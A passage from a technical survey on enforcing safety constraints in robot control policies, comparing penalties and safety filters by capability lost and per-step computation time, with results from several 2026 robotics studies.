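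The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The original text gave 14 January for the directive's repeal, and IBF Solutions lists the correction. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, a 2026 regulation amended the rules to fit better with the EU's AI Act but kept the January 2027 date.

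## What each kind of constraint costs in capability and on-board computation

A safety requirement costs some capability however engineers enforce it. A delivery robot that must never crash has to give up its faster, riskier route, and no better filter or longer training will bring that route back. The remaining losses come from the method of enforcement:

| Loss | Usual cause | What reduces it |
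|---|---|---|
| The constraint forbids states that are in fact safe | Margins in external limits; buffers that some proofs about networks need | Better models and sensors, but not more training |
| An intervention puts a competent policy in an unfamiliar situation | An external filter added to a policy that trained without one | Training with the filter, or a different form of intervention |
| Learning slows down or goes wrong | Filters that hide the effect of the proposed command; cost budgets that need many fresh runs | More training, if the data still show which commands are better |
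| The policy becomes timid | Internal penalties | A better-tuned penalty and less random exploration |

When a cautious braking assumption slows the robot driving at a wall, better measurements of its brakes can recover the lost speed, but more training cannot. Learned filters can also be restrictive for no physical reason. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a filter trained without one regularisation term was still good for a cart balancing a pole, but control performance was weaker.

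Interventions reduce performance most when the policy was trained without them. In Römer and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm performed well when a filter slowed it along its own path, but often failed when a barrier filter pushed it off that path. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* points out that researchers have mostly studied which safe command to substitute and paid little attention to when and how strongly to intervene.

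Filters can speed up learning, as they did for Oh and colleagues' simulated car. They can also hinder it through action aliasing, a problem that more training doesn't always fix.

An external limit can leave a command alone until it reaches the limit, whereas a penalty can make a policy keep its distance. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 3 m/s earns 1 point per m/s and loses 10 points whenever it exceeds 1.63 m/s. While it learns, its speed varies at random around an average m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. Its expected score is

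m − 10 Pr(speed > 1.63),

which is highest at m = 1.36 m/s. Reducing the random variation to 0.02 m/s raises the best average to 1.56 m/s.

A controller can also become cautious where there is no danger, because its network uses the same weights everywhere. If the penalty is too high, more training won't help, since overly cautious behaviour then earns the best score. One of the fixed penalties in the CPO experiments led to this kind of behaviour. But excessive caution is avoidable, since SafeVLA's adjustable penalty did not reduce its success rate.

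### A monitor that understands less than the policy

One objection to external constraints is that a monitor simple enough to certify represents the scene in less detail than the policy it overrides. A laser scanner cannot distinguish a worker from a trolley, so a factory arm stops for both, even if its policy could tell them apart. The usual reply is that the monitor needs only to represent the failure set and check whether the robot can still avoid it, which requires no information about the task.

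Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested how the information available to a safety filter affects which actions it refuses. In their simulation, a planner steered a ball through a maze containing a block that only the camera could detect. A network compressed the images and the ball's position and speed into a *latent*, a list of 192 numbers, which the planner worked from. The filter checked each action and replaced any it classified as unsafe with braking.

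If a safe scene and a dangerous one produce the same latent, a filter that uses only the latent must either allow a given action in both or block it in both. To measure how many safe actions this could lose, the team grouped similar latents and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell can block every recorded dangerous action only by blocking every cell that contains one, including the safe actions in it. With the planner's latent, 96–97% of safe actions were in such cells. With a separate 20-number latent from a network trained only to predict danger, 44–46% were.

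The team then built filters that could make finer distinctions. They scored 598 dangerous actions and set each filter's threshold at the 11th-lowest score, so that it would wrongly accept about 2% of dangerous actions:

| Latent that the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions involving the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% |
| Planner's latent | 30% | 15% | 39% |
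| Planner's latent, retrained to predict danger as well | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate latent, trained only on danger | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner's network had discarded information about the block, although the block was visible in the images, because it had learned to predict the next latent rather than danger. The planner's latent was therefore worse for safety despite containing more numbers, which supports the reply. A stricter threshold increased the difference. When the filter accepted only 0.2% of dangerous actions, it refused 28% of safe actions with the separate latent and 67% with the planner's.

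This evidence comes from one simulated maze, and the 2% is an average over dangerous actions like those in the calibration data. The separate network is also a learned component that nobody has certified. The reply is weakest when determining which states count as failures requires scene understanding. A monitor that must keep knives away from children has to recognise both, and may need nearly as much scene understanding as the policy.

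### Checking a plan instead of computing one

Internal constraints add most of their computation before deployment. Training takes longer, and proving properties of the network can take days, as it did with Reluplex. On board, the policy usually runs as fast as any other network of its size. External constraints add computation at every control step. They also need preparation, but engineers can reuse it for other policies.

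Full predictive optimisation, in which the robot searches for the best sequence of future commands at each step, needs the most on-board computation. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the optimiser with a neural network and a filter, a combination called Safe Seq-AMPC. The network proposes a plan of 10 or 20 commands. Its training used the optimiser's objective and the robot's equations of motion instead of recorded solutions, and took 0.2 to 1.7 hours on a graphics processor.

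The filter always has a backup plan that satisfies the constraints. After each step, it removes the command just used and adds one from a simple controller that keeps the robot safe near its goal. It accepts the network's new plan only if that plan satisfies all the constraints and

J(new plan) ≤ J(backup plan) + ε,

where J is the predicted cost, based on distance from the goal and control effort. Otherwise the robot follows the backup.

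The team tested a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a seven-joint arm reaching into a shelf. Without the filter, 0.6 to 7.0% of episodes broke a constraint. With it, none did in 3,000 test episodes for each of three policies per task. The simulator matched the filter's model exactly and the measurements had no errors in these tests, and the guarantee does not cover model error or noise.

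With ε = 0, the filter rejected most of the network's plans on two of the tasks, applying only 35.7% on the vehicle and 4.4% on the arm. Near the goal, both costs approach zero, so the filter rejected plans that were only slightly worse than the backup. The team therefore allowed ε to be up to 0.9ℓ, where ℓ is the cost of the previous step, with a fixed upper limit. The backup's predicted cost is at least ℓ lower than that of the previous plan, so even with this tolerance the predicted cost falls by at least 0.1ℓ per step and the robot still converges to its goal. With the tolerance added and the safety constraints unchanged, the filter applied 98.3% of the plans on the vehicle and 97.1% on the arm.

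The capability lost by rejecting a proposal depends on how good the backup is, so a high rejection rate need not mean a large loss. When the arm followed an initial plan from the optimiser, its total cost matched the optimiser's, and using the network made it 0.26% higher. When the initial plan was poor, following it gave a total cost 71% higher than the optimiser's, and using the network reduced this gap to 5%.

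Each decision took 0.32 to 0.46 ms on one processor core, including the network, compared with an average of 12 to 35 ms for the optimiser.

### Simulating many backups at once

A filter with a single backup forbids any state from which that backup would fail, even if another manoeuvre would work. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, give the filter a library of fallback manoeuvres, such as braking, turning or entering a side room. At each step, the filter:

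1. Simulates every manoeuvre in parallel for a few seconds and discards those that would break a constraint.
2. Calculates which commands would satisfy a barrier condition for each remaining manoeuvre.
3. Selects the manoeuvre that allows the widest range of commands.
4. Changes the policy's command as little as possible to bring it within that range.

The library can also include the policy's own planned motion, which makes the filter less likely to reject a safe plan just because the prepared backups are poor.

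In one simulation, a hospital robot with a top speed of 2.85 m/s met stretchers that filled the corridor and moved at 3 m/s. It could not avoid them by stopping or outrunning them, so it had to wait in a room. The filter with a library of backups succeeded in 86 of 100 cases, while the best filter with a single backup succeeded in 14. The comparison favours the library because the single backup only retraced the robot's route.

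A version that chose the manoeuvre requiring the smallest immediate change succeeded only once. Kim and colleagues suggest that it kept the robot on its route until there was too little time or space to escape, so a filter that interferes least at each step can do badly over a whole run. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) addresses this with a filter that learns to predict how much intervention will be needed later. In 100 collision-avoidance tests, the filter roughly halved average intervention effort compared with a conventional barrier filter.

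In simulation, Kim and colleagues measured mean computation times of 2.5 to 23.4 ms per step on a laptop. For a drone in a warehouse, increasing the library from 6 to 66 manoeuvres raised the mean time from 13.5 to 23.4 ms and reduced failures from 8 to 0 in 100 runs. On a real quadrotor with 20 manoeuvres, the filter took about 32 ms per step on average on the onboard computer, which sent commands every 50 ms. Kim and colleagues don't report worst-case times.

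The filter guarantees lasting safety only if the barrier conditions are valid, every manoeuvre ends in a state where the robot can remain safe, and the model and obstacles stay as assumed. Without such an end state, each simulation establishes safety only for the next few seconds.

### A filter for cruise control

The filter can be much simpler for a car that only chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds one to cruise-control policies with frozen weights. The car must keep a gap of at least 3 m plus the distance it travels in 1.5 s. The filter predicts the next 0.1 s with up to eight models of the car, which differ in mass, road slope and response to commands. It adds a margin based on recent prediction errors and picks the acceptable command closest to the policy's.

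In 2,400 simulated runs, the car kept the required gap throughout 94.3% of runs with the filter and 41.7% without it. Using the filter reduced collisions from 904 to zero. The filter changed the command on 6.6% of steps. These test results don't guarantee safety, and the filter had exact information from the simulator.

On an ordinary processor, a complete step took an average of 1.992 ms over 27,000 steps, with a 95th percentile of 2.781 ms. The filter took 1.591 ms of that average, or about 80%, but the whole step used only 2% of the 100 ms between commands.

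A barrier filter that always used all eight models was safer than the adaptive filter, keeping the gap in 99.0% of runs. In a separate timing test, the adaptive filter averaged 2.43 ms per step and kept the gap in 161 of 180 runs, while the barrier filter averaged 3.09 ms and kept it in 170. Each cycle lasts 100 ms, so saving 0.66 ms does not justify the lower safety.

The solver could also fail. In a test of 90,000 steps, the adaptive filter fell back to maximum braking 1,241 times. In 808 of these cases, no command satisfied all the active models. In the other 433, an acceptable command existed but the solver failed to return it, so the car braked as hard as possible when it didn't need to.

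### The slowest step sets the limit

These mean times come from different computers and tasks, so only the large differences between them are informative:

| Added work at each step | Examples and mean times |
|---|---|
| None | Policies with only a training penalty or cost budget |
| A few comparisons or a table lookup | The F-15's floating limiter and the quadrotor's safe set: times not reported |
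| A check on one planned manoeuvre | Path-consistent braking: 0.20 ms; Safe Seq-AMPC: 0.32–0.46 ms, including its network |
| A small optimisation problem | AEGIS: 0.36 ms; barrier filter on the robot arm: 0.64 ms; cruise control: 1.6 ms |
| Simulations of several backups | Policy Library CBF: 2.5–23.4 ms on a laptop, about 32 ms on the drone |
| Full predictive optimisation | Clement and colleagues' optimiser: 12–35 ms; the optimiser in Kim and colleagues' warehouse test: 688 ms |

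For safety, the slowest step matters more than the average, because a robot keeps moving while it waits for a command. On the arm, Clement and colleagues' optimiser averaged 35.3 ms with a standard deviation of 270.2 ms. Since the mean of the squared times cannot exceed the longest time multiplied by the mean time, at least one decision must have taken

(270.2² + 35.3²)/35.3 ≈ 2,100 ms.

Suppose the robot driving at a wall had to wait for this optimiser before braking, in addition to its 0.1 s delay. At 1.5 m from the wall, with good brakes, its speed limit would be 2.19 m/s if the optimiser took its mean time and 0.64 m/s if it took 2.1 s. Safe Seq-AMPC's times on the arm had a standard deviation of only 0.012 ms, because the network and the check do nearly the same work at every step.

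An optimiser can still be useful if the robot, like the arm with path-consistent braking, has a verified backup ready at the deadline.

The table below brings together the eight systems from the earlier sections:

| System | Place of the constraint | Guarantee | Measured loss | Runtime cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 autopilot | Internal: rule that changes the gains | None | Not reported separately; pilots rated it about equal to fixed gains in most phases of flight | Not reported |
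| F-15 with learning networks | External limiter, plus internal limits on weights and learning | Bound on the networks' commands, not on structural loads | A few needless disengagements in aggressive flying; lost correction not reported | A few additions and comparisons per axis; time not reported |
| Collision-avoidance networks | Internal: fixed weights, checked before use | Proved properties of single advisories, not whole flights | No clear loss: 1.451 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 for the table | None from the proofs; the networks ran 3% faster than the table |
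| Quadrotor with a safe set | External filter | Stays in the safe set if disturbances remain within the bound | Could not follow the low part of its path for several seconds; no overall figure reported | Table lookup; about 2 s to recalculate the set in the background |
| Simulated car | Internal cost budget (CPO) | None in practice; the budget limits only average cost | Much lower reward than filtered training in the same number of steps; caught up in Goal with longer training | None |
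| | External rollout filter | No collisions, given an exact simulator and fixed obstacles | None: reward equal to or higher than without the filter | Up to 100 simulated steps per command; time not reported |
| Humanoid trained with a filter | Internal once engineers remove the filter | None | Not reported for the humanoid; the point robot succeeded in 92.7% of tests, against 99.0% with the filter kept | None |
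| Robot arms near people | External: protective zones | Arm at rest before a person reaches it, within stated speeds and delays | About 8% of output from poorly chosen zones; total loss not reported | Not reported |
| | External: path-consistent braking | Same, for any policy that supplies waypoints | No clear loss: 80% average success, against 79% without the filter | 0.20 ms per check; about 5 ms for a new path |
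| Robots run by vision-language models | Internal: SafeVLA | None; training limits only average cost | None: success about 3 points higher | None |
| | External: AEGIS | Gripper avoids the named obstacle if perception is correct | Success 8 points lower on the longest tasks, but 10 points higher on average | 0.36 ms, without the time to recognise the obstacle |
| | External: RoboGuard | Plan satisfies the generated rules | None in ten harmless tasks | One language-model query per check; time not reported |
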